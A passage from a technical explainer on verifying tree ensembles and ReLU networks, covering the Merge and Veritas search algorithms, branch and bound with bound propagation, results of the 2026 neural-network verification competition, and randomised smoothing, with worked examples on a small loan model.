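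If every two boxes in a set overlap, at least one input lies in all of them. For each feature, every box contributes an interval. The interval that starts last overlaps the interval that ends first, so the last start comes before the first end, and any value between them lies in every interval. Choosing such a value for each feature gives an input that lies in all of the boxes. The loan model's graph has six cliques with one leaf from each tree, and each clique corresponds to one of the model's six boxes.

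The largest sum of the ensemble is therefore the largest sum of leaf values in any such clique. Ignoring the edges and adding up each tree's best leaf gives the familiar bound of 6. To improve it, Chen and colleagues merge small groups of trees, a procedure Devos and colleagues call Merge. Each clique within a group becomes one merged leaf, whose box is the overlap of the original boxes and whose value is the sum of the original values. The group then behaves like a single larger tree, and adding up the best leaves gives a new bound that accounts for all conflicts within groups but none between them.

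How much a merge helps depends on which trees it combines. These are the possible first merges for the loan model:

| Trees merged | Values of the merged leaves | Best leaf of the other tree | New bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −1, −4, 3, 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 and 3 | −2, 2, −1, 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 and 3 | 3, 0, 0, 2 | 1 | 4 |

The bound of 6 relies on b₁ and c₃, so it stays at 6 until trees 2 and 3 are in the same group. Merge takes the trees in order. With groups of two, it would first merge trees 1 and 2, which produces four merged leaves but doesn't change the bound. The next level would merge all the trees and lower the bound to 4. If groups are merged two at a time, an ensemble of 100 trees needs seven levels, but the number of merged leaves can grow so quickly that, as Devos and colleagues point out, the procedure often completes only two or three.

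Chen and colleagues also describe a way to compute a bound using some of the edges without merging anything. The method arranges the trees in a row and finds the path with the highest sum from the first tree to the last, using only edges between neighbouring trees. This is quick, because the best path to a leaf is the leaf itself plus the best path to one of its neighbours in the previous tree. With the loan model's trees in the order 1, 2, 3, the best path is a₂, b₁, c₁, with a sum of 4. In the order 2, 1, 3, trees 2 and 3 are no longer neighbours, so the path b₁, a₂, c₃ is allowed and the bound is 6 again.

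To verify a property within a box of inputs, Merge first deletes every leaf whose box lies outside it. For the refused 25-year-old, with changes of less than 5 in either feature, only a₁, b₁ and c₁ remain. Their sum is 0, which proves the decision stable without a single merge. Besides robustness, Chen and colleagues use this method to check whether a feature is irrelevant to a particular decision, meaning that the feature can take any value while the others stay fixed and the decision still cannot change.

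Merge can produce a counterexample only after combining all the trees. Before that, the best leaves of different groups may conflict, so their sum may not be the ensemble's output for any input. If the procedure stops early with a bound above the cut-off, it has neither proved nor disproved the property.

### How Veritas builds one configuration at a time

Devos and colleagues look for the same clique, but their algorithm, Veritas, builds it one leaf at a time, always extending the most promising partial clique.

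A state is a sequence of leaves, one from each of the first m trees, whose boxes all overlap. The search starts with the empty sequence. Expanding a state creates a new state for each leaf of the next tree whose box overlaps the current state's box. A state with a leaf from every tree is an output configuration, and the search can reach every output configuration because any initial part of one is a valid state. Since the order of the trees is fixed, there is only one route to each configuration, so the search never has to check whether it has seen a state before.

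Two numbers determine how promising a state s is:

- g(s) is the sum of the leaf values already in the state.
- h(s) is an estimate of what the remaining trees can add. For each of them, it takes the highest leaf value among the leaves that still overlap with the state's box, and adds these values up.

Veritas scores each state s by f(s) = g(s) + h(s). It keeps a list of open states, which it has created but not yet expanded, and repeatedly removes the one with the highest f and adds its expansions to the list. The search ends when the removed state is a full configuration. This is the A-star algorithm, more often used to find shortest paths, adapted to maximisation.

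The following table traces the search for the loan model's largest sum.

| State expanded | New states, with g + h = f | Highest f in the list |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | [ ]: 0 + 6 = 6 | 6 |
| [ ] | [a₂]: 1 + 5 = 6; [a₁]: −3 + 3 = 0 | 6 |
| [a₂] | [a₂, b₁]: 3 + 1 = 4; [a₂, b₂]: 0 + 3 = 3 | 4 |
| [a₂, b₁] | [a₂, b₁, c₁]: 4 + 0 = 4; [a₂, b₁, c₂]: 1 + 0 = 1 | 4 |

Requiring an income of at least 40 keeps the bound f at 6, because leaves b₁ and c₃ are both still available. An income under 40 rules out c₂ and c₃, and f drops to 0. For incomes of at least 40, adding an age under 30 rules out c₃, so c₁ becomes the best leaf of tree 3 and f falls to 4. Adding an age of 30 or over keeps c₃ but rules out b₁, so f is 3. The next expansion produces a full configuration with a sum of 4. No other open state has a higher f, so Veritas returns this configuration. It computes f for [a₁] and [a₂, b₂], which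 together contain four of the model's six configurations, but never expands them.

The answer is always optimal because the estimate h(s) is admissible, meaning that it is never lower than the amount that any full configuration extending state s adds to it. All leaves in such a configuration share a common input, so the ones it adds must overlap with the box of s. For each remaining tree, h(s) takes the maximum over a set of leaves that includes the one the configuration uses. So f(s) is never lower than the configuration's final sum.

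Suppose that Veritas removes a full configuration with sum v from the list. No trees remain, so its h is 0 and its f is v. Veritas removes the state with the highest f, so every state still in the list has an f of at most v. Any full configuration not yet removed is either in the list or extends a state in it, so its sum is also at most v. The first full configuration that Veritas removes therefore has the highest possible sum.

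The proof holds only if the search stops when a full configuration leaves the list, not when one enters. In the last row of the table, [a₂, b₁, c₂] also enters the list as a full configuration, but its sum is only 1.

This stopping rule would be wrong in many maximisation problems. *Max Is More than Min* (Stern, Kiesel et al., 2014) studies the search for the longest path through a graph, where a path that has reached a goal may still be able to continue and become longer. The search therefore has to go on until nothing in the list could beat the best solution found so far. Veritas can stop earlier because a configuration with a leaf from every tree cannot be extended.

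The estimate also never rises as a state grows. A new leaf's value cannot exceed the maximum included in h for its tree, and adding the leaf can only shrink the box, so no new leaves become available in the other trees. The highest f in the list therefore never rises. If Veritas continues after the first answer, it produces the remaining configurations in descending order of their sums, which is useful for finding many examples of high outputs.

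The order of the trees affects how much work the search does but not the answer. If tree 3 came first in the loan model, the first expansion would already separate b₁ from c₃ and lower the bound to 4.

Computing h for each new state requires comparing its box with every leaf of the remaining trees, but the search does this work only where a high sum still seems possible. To reach a clique of m leaves, it needs only the m − 1 smaller cliques along the way, whereas Merge lists every clique at one level before starting on the next.

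### Bounds before the search is finished

At any time during the search, the highest f in the open list is an upper bound on the true maximum, by the same argument as in the proof. If the lender only wanted to show that no sum exceeds 5, Veritas could stop after its second expansion, when the bound reaches 4, without having found any configuration.

A lower bound requires a full configuration, and the plain search may take a long time to produce one. States with few leaves get most of their f from h, which is an optimistic estimate for the remaining trees. Because f falls as the search goes deeper, the algorithm keeps returning to states with few leaves, whose f is still higher. Devos and colleagues therefore multiply h by a factor w between 0 and 1 and rank states by g + w·h. This reduces the advantage of states with few leaves, so the search completes a configuration sooner.

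The loan model shows the effect if its trees come in the order 3, 1, 2 and w is 0.6. After the first expansion, [c₃] has a weighted score of 3 + 0.6 × 0 = 3 and [c₁] has 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.8. The search extends [c₃] to the complete configuration [c₃, a₂, b₂], which has a sum of 3. Nothing else in the list scores above 2.8, so the search returns this configuration, although the true maximum of 4 lies under [c₁].

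Any configuration found in this way gives a valid lower bound. Devos and colleagues also claim an upper bound: if the returned sum is v, the true maximum is at most v/w. In the example, this gives 3 ÷ 0.6 = 5, which is correct. The derivation is short. When the search returns v, either it has already found a best configuration or the list contains a state s from which one is still reachable. In the second case:

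1. v ≥ g(s) + w·h(s), because the returned configuration had the highest weighted score.
2. g(s) + w·h(s) ≥ w·(g(s) + h(s)), because g(s) ≥ w·g(s).
3. w·(g(s) + h(s)) ≥ w × the true maximum, because h is admissible.

Dividing by w gives the claimed bound, but the second step holds only if g(s) is not negative. If g(s) is −1 and w is 0.6, then w·g(s) is −0.6, which is larger than g(s). Nobody knows in advance which state leads to the maximum, so a user relying on the guarantee has to make sure that all partial sums are non-negative. Devos and colleagues do not state this condition. They take the weighting scheme from *ARA*, in which Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun minimise the cost of a path and require every step to have a positive cost. Leaf values can be negative, as three of the seven in the loan model are.

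The condition matters even when a change to the trees affects no decision. Suppose the lender searches for the largest violation score, the sum minus 2, by subtracting 2 from every leaf of tree 3. The weighted search returns the same configuration as before, but c₁ now has a value of −1 and the guarantee fails. Adding a constant to each tree's leaves so that none is negative restores a weaker guarantee. For the loan model, the constants are 3, 1 and 2, a total of 6.

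| Leaf values | Sum returned (v) | Claimed limit (v ÷ 0.6) | True maximum | Claimed limit on the original scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 subtracted from tree 3 | 1 | 1.67 | 2 | 3.67 (false) |
| Shifted so that none is negative | 9 | 15 | 10 | 9 |

In general, shifting the leaves upwards by a total of S raises the limit, measured on the original scale, by S × (1/w − 1). With hundreds of trees, S can be large enough to make the limit useless. The plain search doesn't have this problem because every state contains or estimates exactly one leaf per tree, so a shift adds the same amount to every f and doesn't change the search order.

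Veritas does not need the ratio to get upper bounds. Likhachev and colleagues point out that the unweighted f-values of the open states also give a bound. In the example, the unweighted f of [c₁] is 4, so the maximum must lie between 3 and 4. The bound holds whatever the signs of the leaves. Devos and colleagues report that the upper bounds from the plain search generally converge faster and more smoothly than those from the weighted search, and they use the weighted search mainly to find full configurations quickly.

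Each time the weighted search finds a configuration, it can raise w, re-sort the same list with the new weight, and continue. If w rises to 1 in the example, [c₁] moves to the top of the list, and two more expansions complete the configuration with a sum of 4. The search does not have to repeat its work on [c₃].

### How constraints remove states

Veritas handles a constraint by testing each new state and discarding it at once if no input in its box satisfies the constraint. This is safe because boxes only shrink as the search continues. The simplest method would be to run the search without the constraint and throw away every result that violates it, but this could mean going through thousands of high-scoring configurations that no permitted input can reach.

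If the constraint is just a range for each feature, Veritas can delete the impossible leaves before it starts, as Merge does. Restricting the loan model to applicants under 30 removes b₂ and c₃, so the initial bound is 4.

Other constraints require a test for each state. In the YouTube example, the search may add at most k words. The box of a state requires some words to be present and others to be absent, and leaves the rest open. Open words need not be added, so the smallest possible number of additions is the number of new words the box requires. If this number exceeds k, Veritas rejects the state.

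In the football model, exactly one of the features for action types must be "yes", so a state fails the test if its box requires two of them to be "yes", or all of them to be "no". Kantchelian and colleagues can express the same rule as one equation in their program. If there are K such features, each with a variable that is 1 when the feature is "no", the variables must add up to K − 1.

A constraint that links two features can be just as easy to test. One example is the claim from the previous section that the sum never falls below 0 for applicants whose income is at least twice their age. The state [a₁, b₂] contains incomes under 40 and ages of 30 and over. Every income in this box is less than twice the lowest age, so no applicant in it meets the condition, and the search excludes the configuration with a sum of −3.

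Wrongly rejecting a state is the more serious mistake in this test, because the search may then miss the maximum and the upper bound is no longer valid. If the test wrongly accepts a state, the upper bound is still valid but may be looser than necessary, and the search may return a configuration that no permitted input can produce.

The estimate h also ignores these constraints and uses only whether boxes overlap. In the football model, it may combine one tree's best leaf for a pass with another's best leaf for a shot, although no action is both. The bound remains correct, but it can stay too high until the search has fixed enough leaves to expose the contradiction.

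With suitable constraints, the search can show what a model has learned about a narrow set of situations. Devos and colleagues had Veritas generate 200 shots from outside the penalty area that a second football model, which predicts whether a shot will result in a goal, gave the highest chance of scoring. One cluster was directly in front of the goal, as a coach would expect, but others were near the corner flags. The data contained only 11 shots from within 5 metres of the corner spots, of which 8 were goals. Devos and colleagues suspect that the people who annotated the matches usually recorded a kick from there as a pass or a cross, and called it a shot only when it resulted in a goal or a save. The model had apparently learned to give shots from there a high chance of scoring because of how the annotators recorded them.

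Other verification tools can use Veritas to answer their queries. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues took a method for checking the safety of neural networks that choose actions and extended it to tree ensembles by replacing its SMT queries with queries to Veritas.

### Searching for two inputs at once

The general formula maximises T₂(x₂) − T₁(x₁) over pairs of inputs, so Devos and colleagues give each state two sequences of leaves, one for each input, and expand them in turn. For x₂, the search uses the same f as before, which is an upper bound on T₂(x₂). For x₁, it computes a lower bound on T₁(x₁) by taking the lowest leaf still available in each remaining tree instead of the highest. The upper bound minus the lower bound is never less than the true difference, so the estimate is admissible and the earlier proof applies.

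Suppose the lender wants to know how much age alone can change the loan model's sum. The constraint is that both applicants have the same income, so Veritas rejects a state if the two income ranges do not overlap. These are the states that it creates:

| Leaves for x₁ | Leaves for x₂ | Bound on T(x₂) − T(x₁) |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 6 − (−6) = 12 |
| a₁ | none | 6 − (−3) = 9 |
| a₂ | none | 6 − (−2) = 8 |
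| a₁ | a₁ | 0 − (−3) = 3 |
| a₂ | a₂ | 6 − (−2) = 8 |
| a₂, b₁ | a₂ | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| a₂, b₂ | a₂ | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| a₂, b₁ | a₂, b₁ | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| a₂, b₁ | a₂, b₂ | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| a₂, b₂ | a₂, b₁ | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| a₂, b₂ | a₂, b₂ | 3 − 1 = 2 |

After six expansions, the bound has fallen from 12 to 3, the true maximum. After a few more, the search finds a pair that reaches this maximum, such as two applicants with an income of 20, one aged 35 and the other 25.

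The early bounds are so high because Veritas estimates the outputs for x₁ and x₂ separately. In the second row, x₁ has an income under 40, so x₂ must have one too, and the sum for x₂ can be at most 0. The estimate for x₂ is still 6 because Veritas uses the constraint only to decide whether to accept a state, not to score it. Passing the income range of x₁ on to x₂ would have given the bound of 3 a step earlier. When a fairness check compares two people who agree on dozens of features and differ on one, the estimates leave out a lot of this shared information. *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* develops a separate framework for the narrower question of how sensitive an ensemble is to particular features, and also takes the model's confidence into account.

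Comparing two models on the same input needs only one sequence. Chen and colleagues compare two classes by reversing the sign of every leaf value for one of them and pooling the trees of both into a single ensemble. A lender can use the same method to find what dropping tree 3 would change. The pooled ensemble has the three original trees and negated copies of trees 1 and 2. Once a state contains a₂, the only leaf still available in the negated copy of tree 1 is the one worth −1, so the two leaves cancel. Fixing a leaf of tree 2 cancels that tree with its negated copy in the same way, and the bound is then the value of the best leaf still available in tree 3.

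## How does the search work in neural networks?

In principle, a verifier could solve one linear program for each region where a ReLU network is linear and keep the smallest result. All but tiny networks have too many regions for this to be practical.

The networks of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, are small by current standards, with five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLU units. Each unit in the first layer divides the input space along a flat boundary, and 50 such boundaries can cut a five-dimensional space into as many as 2,369,936 pieces. Each later layer can cut these pieces again. The 300 units have 2^300 on-off patterns, about 10^90. Most are impossible, but a verifier can't find out which by trying them all. More inputs make more patterns possible. With 784 pixels as inputs, a single layer of 50 units can produce all of its 2^50 patterns, because the boundaries have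 enough dimensions to cross in every combination.

Verifiers therefore bound the output over larger regions, each of which may contain any number of linear pieces.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound is an old optimisation method that splits a problem into parts, bounds the best value in each and discards the parts that cannot contain the optimum. Bunel and colleagues adapted it to neural network verification, and *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) added ways of splitting that suit networks for images. The search minimises the margin by which an input meets the property, so the margin at any single input is an upper bound on the minimum, whereas a single input in Veritas gives a lower bound.

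The search keeps a list of regions with their lower bounds, which at first contains only the input domain. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take a region from the list. Bunel and colleagues take the one with the lowest lower bound, because it holds back the bound for the whole domain.
2. Split it into parts that cover it without overlapping.
3. For each part, run the network on some input to get an upper bound, and compute a lower bound that holds for every input in the part.
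4. Discard every part whose lower bound is above the lowest output found so far. It cannot contain the minimum.
5. Stop when the smallest lower bound in the list is close enough to the lowest output found.

To decide a property, the search can usually stop earlier, once the sign of the minimum is certain.

The one-input network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), with x from 0 to 2, illustrates the steps. The property to verify is that f(x) stays above −0.5. This is true because f(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. A verifier can try to prove this with interval arithmetic, the simplest bounding method, which computes the range of each quantity from the ranges of the quantities used to calculate it.

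| Region of x | Range of ReLU(x) | Range of ReLU(x − 1) | Lower bound on f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

The lower bound for the whole domain is −1, which is below −0.5 and so does not prove the property. It is too low because it combines the first unit's lowest value, at x = 0, with the second unit's highest value, at x = 2. Adding up tree leaves that no single applicant can reach causes the same error. Splitting the domain at x = 1 raises the lower bound to 0 on both halves, which proves the property.

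### Replacing a unit with two lines

Better bounds on a ReLU unit's input can make the split unnecessary. Suppose that the input, z, lies between l and u throughout the region. If l is at least 0, the unit is always on and its output is z. If u is at most 0, the unit is always off and its output is 0. The unit can need a split only if l is negative and u is positive. Such a unit is called unstable because it could be on or off, depending on the input.

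Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, enclose the output of an unstable unit between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The upper line runs from 0 at z = l to u at z = u, and the ReLU curve never rises above it because the curve bends upwards. The lower line passes through the origin with slope α. It lies at or below z for positive z and at or below 0 for negative z, so it never exceeds ReLU(z).

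This replacement is a linear relaxation. Bound propagation uses it to turn the whole network into one linear function of the inputs, working backwards from the output. In the example, the first unit is always on and equals x. The second unit's input, z = x − 1, ranges from −1 to 1, so the unit is unstable and its upper line is (z + 1)/2, or x/2. Since f subtracts this unit, a lower bound on f has to use the upper line:

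f(x) ≥ x − x/2 = x/2 ≥ 0.

This proves the property without any split, because bound propagation keeps x until the last step. Interval arithmetic replaced both units with numbers and lost the fact that they depend on the same x.

In a deeper network, the verifier repeats the substitution layer by layer. It uses a unit's lower line where the unit's coefficient is positive and its upper line where the coefficient is negative. When only the inputs remain, the verifier finds the minimum over a box by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the result smaller. It also needs l and u for every unit, which it can compute by treating that unit as the output of a smaller network.

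The slope α affects how tight the bounds are. An upper bound on f uses the second unit's lower line, which gives f(x) ≤ x − α(x − 1). With α = 0 the bound is 2, with α = ½ it is 1.5, and with α = 1 it is 1, the true maximum. Since every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, a verifier can adjust the slopes by gradient steps, as in training, and stop at any time, and the bound will still be valid.

### Earlier solvers in the same scheme

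Bunel and colleagues showed that two earlier verifiers built on SMT solving, Reluplex and Planet, are special cases of branch and bound. Both split on whether a unit is on or off, and they differ mainly in their relaxations. The toy network from the section on objectives illustrates the difference. It has two units, a = ReLU(s) and b = ReLU(−s), where s = x₁ + x₂. Its output, −a − b = −|x₁ + x₂|, should stay above −5 for inputs between −2 and 2.

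Reluplex searches for a counterexample by giving every variable a value and then repairing the equations that fail. Suppose it starts with all variables at 0 and needs a network output of −5. It sets the outputs of units a and b to 1 and 4, although their inputs are still 0. It then sets the input of b to 4, which requires changing x₁ and x₂ to −2. This makes the input of a −4, for which a ReLU unit returns 0 rather than 1, so Reluplex must make another repair. Such repairs can go on forever, so when Reluplex has repaired a unit too often, it splits the problem into one case where the unit is on and another where it is off. In the worst case, it has to consider every on-off pattern.

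Planet decides directly which units are on or off, one after another, and checks after each decision whether a counterexample is still possible.

To rule out a case, Reluplex lets an unstable unit take any value that is at least 0, at least z and at most u. In the toy network, this allows a = b = 4 with s = 0, so the output could be as low as −8 and the verifier has to split. Planet instead bounds each unit from above with the slanted line from the formula. For a and b, these lines are (s + 4)/2 and (4 − s)/2, which add up to 4 for every s, so the output is at least −4 and Planet proves the property without splitting.

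A mixed-integer program contains the same relaxation. It gives each unstable unit a variable δ that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and caps the unit's output at both uδ and z − l(1 − δ). If δ may be a fraction, the highest output that both caps allow is u(z − l)/(u − l). A general-purpose solver that first drops the whole-number requirement therefore starts from Planet's relaxation.

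### Splitting inputs or splitting units

In the example with one input, splitting at x = 1 both halves the input range and separates the inputs where the second unit is off from those where it is on. With several inputs, these are two different kinds of split, and the choice between them matters in larger networks.

Input splitting cuts the range of one input in two, so each part is still a box. The verifier can then recompute the range of every unit, from the first layer onwards. The simplest rule halves the longest side of the box. Bunel and colleagues also tried a rule that computes a quick lower bound for every possible halving and picks the one that raises the bound most.

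They tested these rules on 188 ACAS Xu properties, using a single processor core. Reluplex settled 79.26% of the properties within two hours each. Branch and bound with the careful rule settled 98.40% within one hour each, and it reached Reluplex's share about a hundred times faster. Much of the gain came from choosing the split well, since the version that halved the longest side did clearly worse with the same bounds. Part of the gap to Reluplex may come from its use of a different and possibly slower linear program solver.

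Halving the range of one input at a time works poorly for images. If a first-layer unit gives equal weight to 784 pixels, halving one pixel's range shrinks the unit's input range by less than 0.1%. Testing every possible halving also takes longer as the number of inputs grows.

Splitting on a unit instead removes that unit's relaxation completely, because the unit is linear in both parts. The extra condition, z ≤ 0 or z ≥ 0, can involve every pixel at once, so the parts are no longer boxes. One such split can therefore tighten the bound much more than halving one pixel's range, but it may do little to tighten the ranges of units in earlier layers.

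A large image network can have thousands of unstable units that the search could split. Bunel and colleagues estimate how much each split would raise the lower bound, and compute these scores for all units in one backward pass. They accept looser bounds for the hidden units, since computing tight ones with linear programs would take too long. In one of their networks for handwritten digits, with 4,804 units, a single linear program took more than two seconds, compared with 0.17 seconds in a smaller version with 1,226 units.

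### Bounding many regions at once

Bound propagation avoids most of these linear programs. Like running or training the network, it consists mainly of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound a large batch of regions at once. Xu and colleagues report a speed-up of about 30 times over basic branch and bound with linear programs, and of up to 3 times over the best complete verifiers of the time.

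If the ranges of the hidden units are fixed, the best choice of slopes gives the same bound as the linear program, so the method can be faster without giving looser bounds. The linear program takes those ranges as given, but Xu and colleagues also adjust the slopes used to compute them, so their bounds can be tighter than the linear program's.

When the search splits on units, bound propagation alone can also fail to detect that a case contains no inputs. Suppose that x in the example runs from −1 to 2 and the search has split on both units. In one of the four cases, the first unit is off and the second is on, which requires x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1, so no input satisfies both conditions. Bound propagation that ignores these conditions computes f(x) = 0 − (x − 1) = 1 − x, with a lower bound of −1 at x = 2. This is below −0.5 and no units are left to split, so the search can never settle the case.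 Xu and colleagues solve a linear program to detect such contradictions, but only when necessary.

Their work became part of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that also builds the conditions of each split into the bound. Any input in the impossible case would satisfy x − 1 ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0. Subtracting non-negative multiples of these two expressions can only lower f, so for any β ≥ 0:

f(x) ≥ (1 − x) − β(x − 1) − (β + 1)(−x) = 1 + β.

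We can make the bound as high as we like by raising β, but only because the case contains no inputs. When a case contains inputs, suitable values of the multipliers β tighten the bound. The verifier adjusts β and the slopes α together by gradient steps.

### What current verifiers can settle

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition compares verifiers every year on a set of benchmarks. Each benchmark is a set of queries, and each query consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven teams with 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks. The organisers ran all tools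 on rented machines of equal cost, most of them with a single GPU.

α,β-CROWN came first and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular queries, or 93.8%. Vibecheck came second with 92.1%, ahead of PyRAT with 79.4% and NeuralSAT with 78.2%. Nearly a third of the queries come from safeNLP, a benchmark with very small networks, and both leaders settled all of these. Without safeNLP, their shares are 90.9% and 88.4%. The table shows how much the results vary between benchmarks.

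| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Time limit per query | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 20 s | 100% | 100% |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 s | 100% | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s | 61.5% | 55.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 480 s | 80.0% | 48.9% |
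| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 100 s | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| VGG16 (images) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 20 min on average | 100% | 88.9% |

Reluplex often ran for hours on ACAS Xu, but this benchmark no longer separates the best tools. Three of them settled every query within the time limit of just under two minutes, although they used GPUs, whereas Bunel and colleagues had used one processor core.

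The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, the largest network, but some of these allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters but were much harder to verify. One reason is that transformers contain non-linear operations other than ReLU, which need their own relaxations. Another is that the benchmark's designers removed every query that a simple bounding method could prove or a gradient-based search could refute. They also removed the easily proven queries for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, so the percentages for these benchmarks don't show what share of ordinary test images a verifier can settle.

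In another experiment in the report, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six image classifiers, all trained to be easy to verify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It failed to finish on 4.99% of the images overall, and on 14.33% for the worst model. One model for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, classified 83.54% of the images correctly, and the verifier proved that 66.04% stayed correct when every colour value could change by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. A model trained for changes of up to 8 was correct on only 57.19% and provably robust on 35.49%. Verification can therefore settle most queries about such models, but robustness to larger changes came with much lower accuracy.

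Kaulen also entered SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples with gradients and then computes bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but produced only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. Splitting and tighter bounds thus matter far more for proofs than for counterexamples. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SuperSimple, which ran on a machine without a GPU.

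Vibecheck took second place. Its developers had Claude Code, an AI programming tool, write it over two months, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines many of the known techniques, including bound propagation with adjustable slopes and branch and bound on a GPU.

The winning team, which developed α,β-CROWN, had some influence on the test because it proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks. On one of these seven, about the stability of a small drone's controller, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 queries, while no other tool settled more than 11.2%.

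### Wrong answers

A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer in the regular track. Agate, an early version of a new tool, gave 955 wrong answers, partly because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10 and SobolBox 2, while CORA and α,β-CROWN gave one each. The organisers found none for Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v or Bright. These totals include claims of a violation without a valid counterexample as well as false proofs.

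False proofs are harder to detect. When tools give conflicting results, the organisers run the claimed counterexample through the network. If the counterexample violates the property, every tool that reported a proof was wrong. But if no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof goes unnoticed. ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries about the vision transformers, whereas α,β-CROWN proved only 123. ACT may be right, but the benchmark's designers had removed queries with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

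Two benchmarks are built to address this problem. SAT ReLU translates logical formulas into networks, so the correct answer to each query is known in advance. All 14 of SuperSimple's wrong answers and CORA's only wrong answer came from this benchmark. SoundnessBench includes properties with hidden counterexamples that gradient-based searches tend to miss. α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer on SoundnessBench, and NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers there.

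SobolBox samples inputs, optimises the most promising ones, and reports a proof if no output it finds comes close enough to a violation. Its author describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". Both of its wrong answers were on networks that generate images.

### Randomised smoothing

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, and many networks in use, including language models, are far larger. Randomised smoothing can give a guarantee for networks of any size if one can run them many times. It uses only the network's outputs, but the guarantee applies to a smoothed version of the classifier rather than the original.

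The method adds random noise to an input many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent class. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, independently for each input number. If the original classifier returns a class with probability p above ½ on noisy copies of x, the smoothed classifier returns the same class for every input whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

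R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, a probability of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and 0.99 gives 1.16.

The noisy copies form a cloud around x. Moving x moves the cloud, and some copies may land where the classifier returns another class. In the worst case, the boundary is flat and perpendicular to the direction of movement, with the original class on the near side and all other classes on the far side. If the near side initially contains a share p of the cloud, the boundary is exactly R from x, so x must move a distance R before the share drops to one half. With any other arrangement of the classes, the share falls no faster.

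In practice, one has to estimate p from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same class, p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 2.46σ. With 100,000 copies, again in perfect agreement, the radius grows only to 3.81σ. Unlucky sampling produces a false certificate with a probability of at most 0.1%. If the bound on p is correct, every input within the radius is safe, not just 99.9% of them.

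The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so anyone relying on it has to use that classifier, which runs the network many times for each decision. Estimating the most frequent class from samples adds another chance of error, and the method may have to decline to answer when the vote is close. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the inputs harder to classify, which usually lowers accuracy.

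A Euclidean radius is also an awkward way to describe small changes to every pixel. If each of 3,072 colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1, may change by 1/255, the image can move a distance of 0.22. With σ = 0.5, certifying this distance requires p to be about 0.67. For the 150,528 inputs of VGG16, the same change per value allows a distance of 1.52, which requires p to be about 0.999.

Two tools in the competition, NNV and n2v, also use a statistical method called conformal inference to offer probabilistic guarantees for large networks. NNV's developers say this method scales better to large networks and inputs than their exact methods.

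Randomised smoothing doesn't produce counterexamples. A small certified radius may mean that a nearby input changes the decision, or only that the worst-case argument gave too small a radius. Each certificate also covers only one class around one input, so it can't show that a higher income never lowers a loan applicant's score. Branch and bound can settle that question if the network is small enough.

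## How hard is the search, and how good are its answers when stopped early?

Branch and bound and Veritas both settle every query if they run for long enough, but some queries would take longer than anyone could wait. Deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete for both tree ensembles and ReLU networks. A problem is in NP if a computer can check any proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would therefore lead to one for every problem in NP, but nobody has found such an algorithm.

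Checking a proposed counterexample only requires running the model on it. Nobody knows a comparably quick way to confirm that a property is true, which requires showing that no counterexample exists.

### Logic puzzles as models

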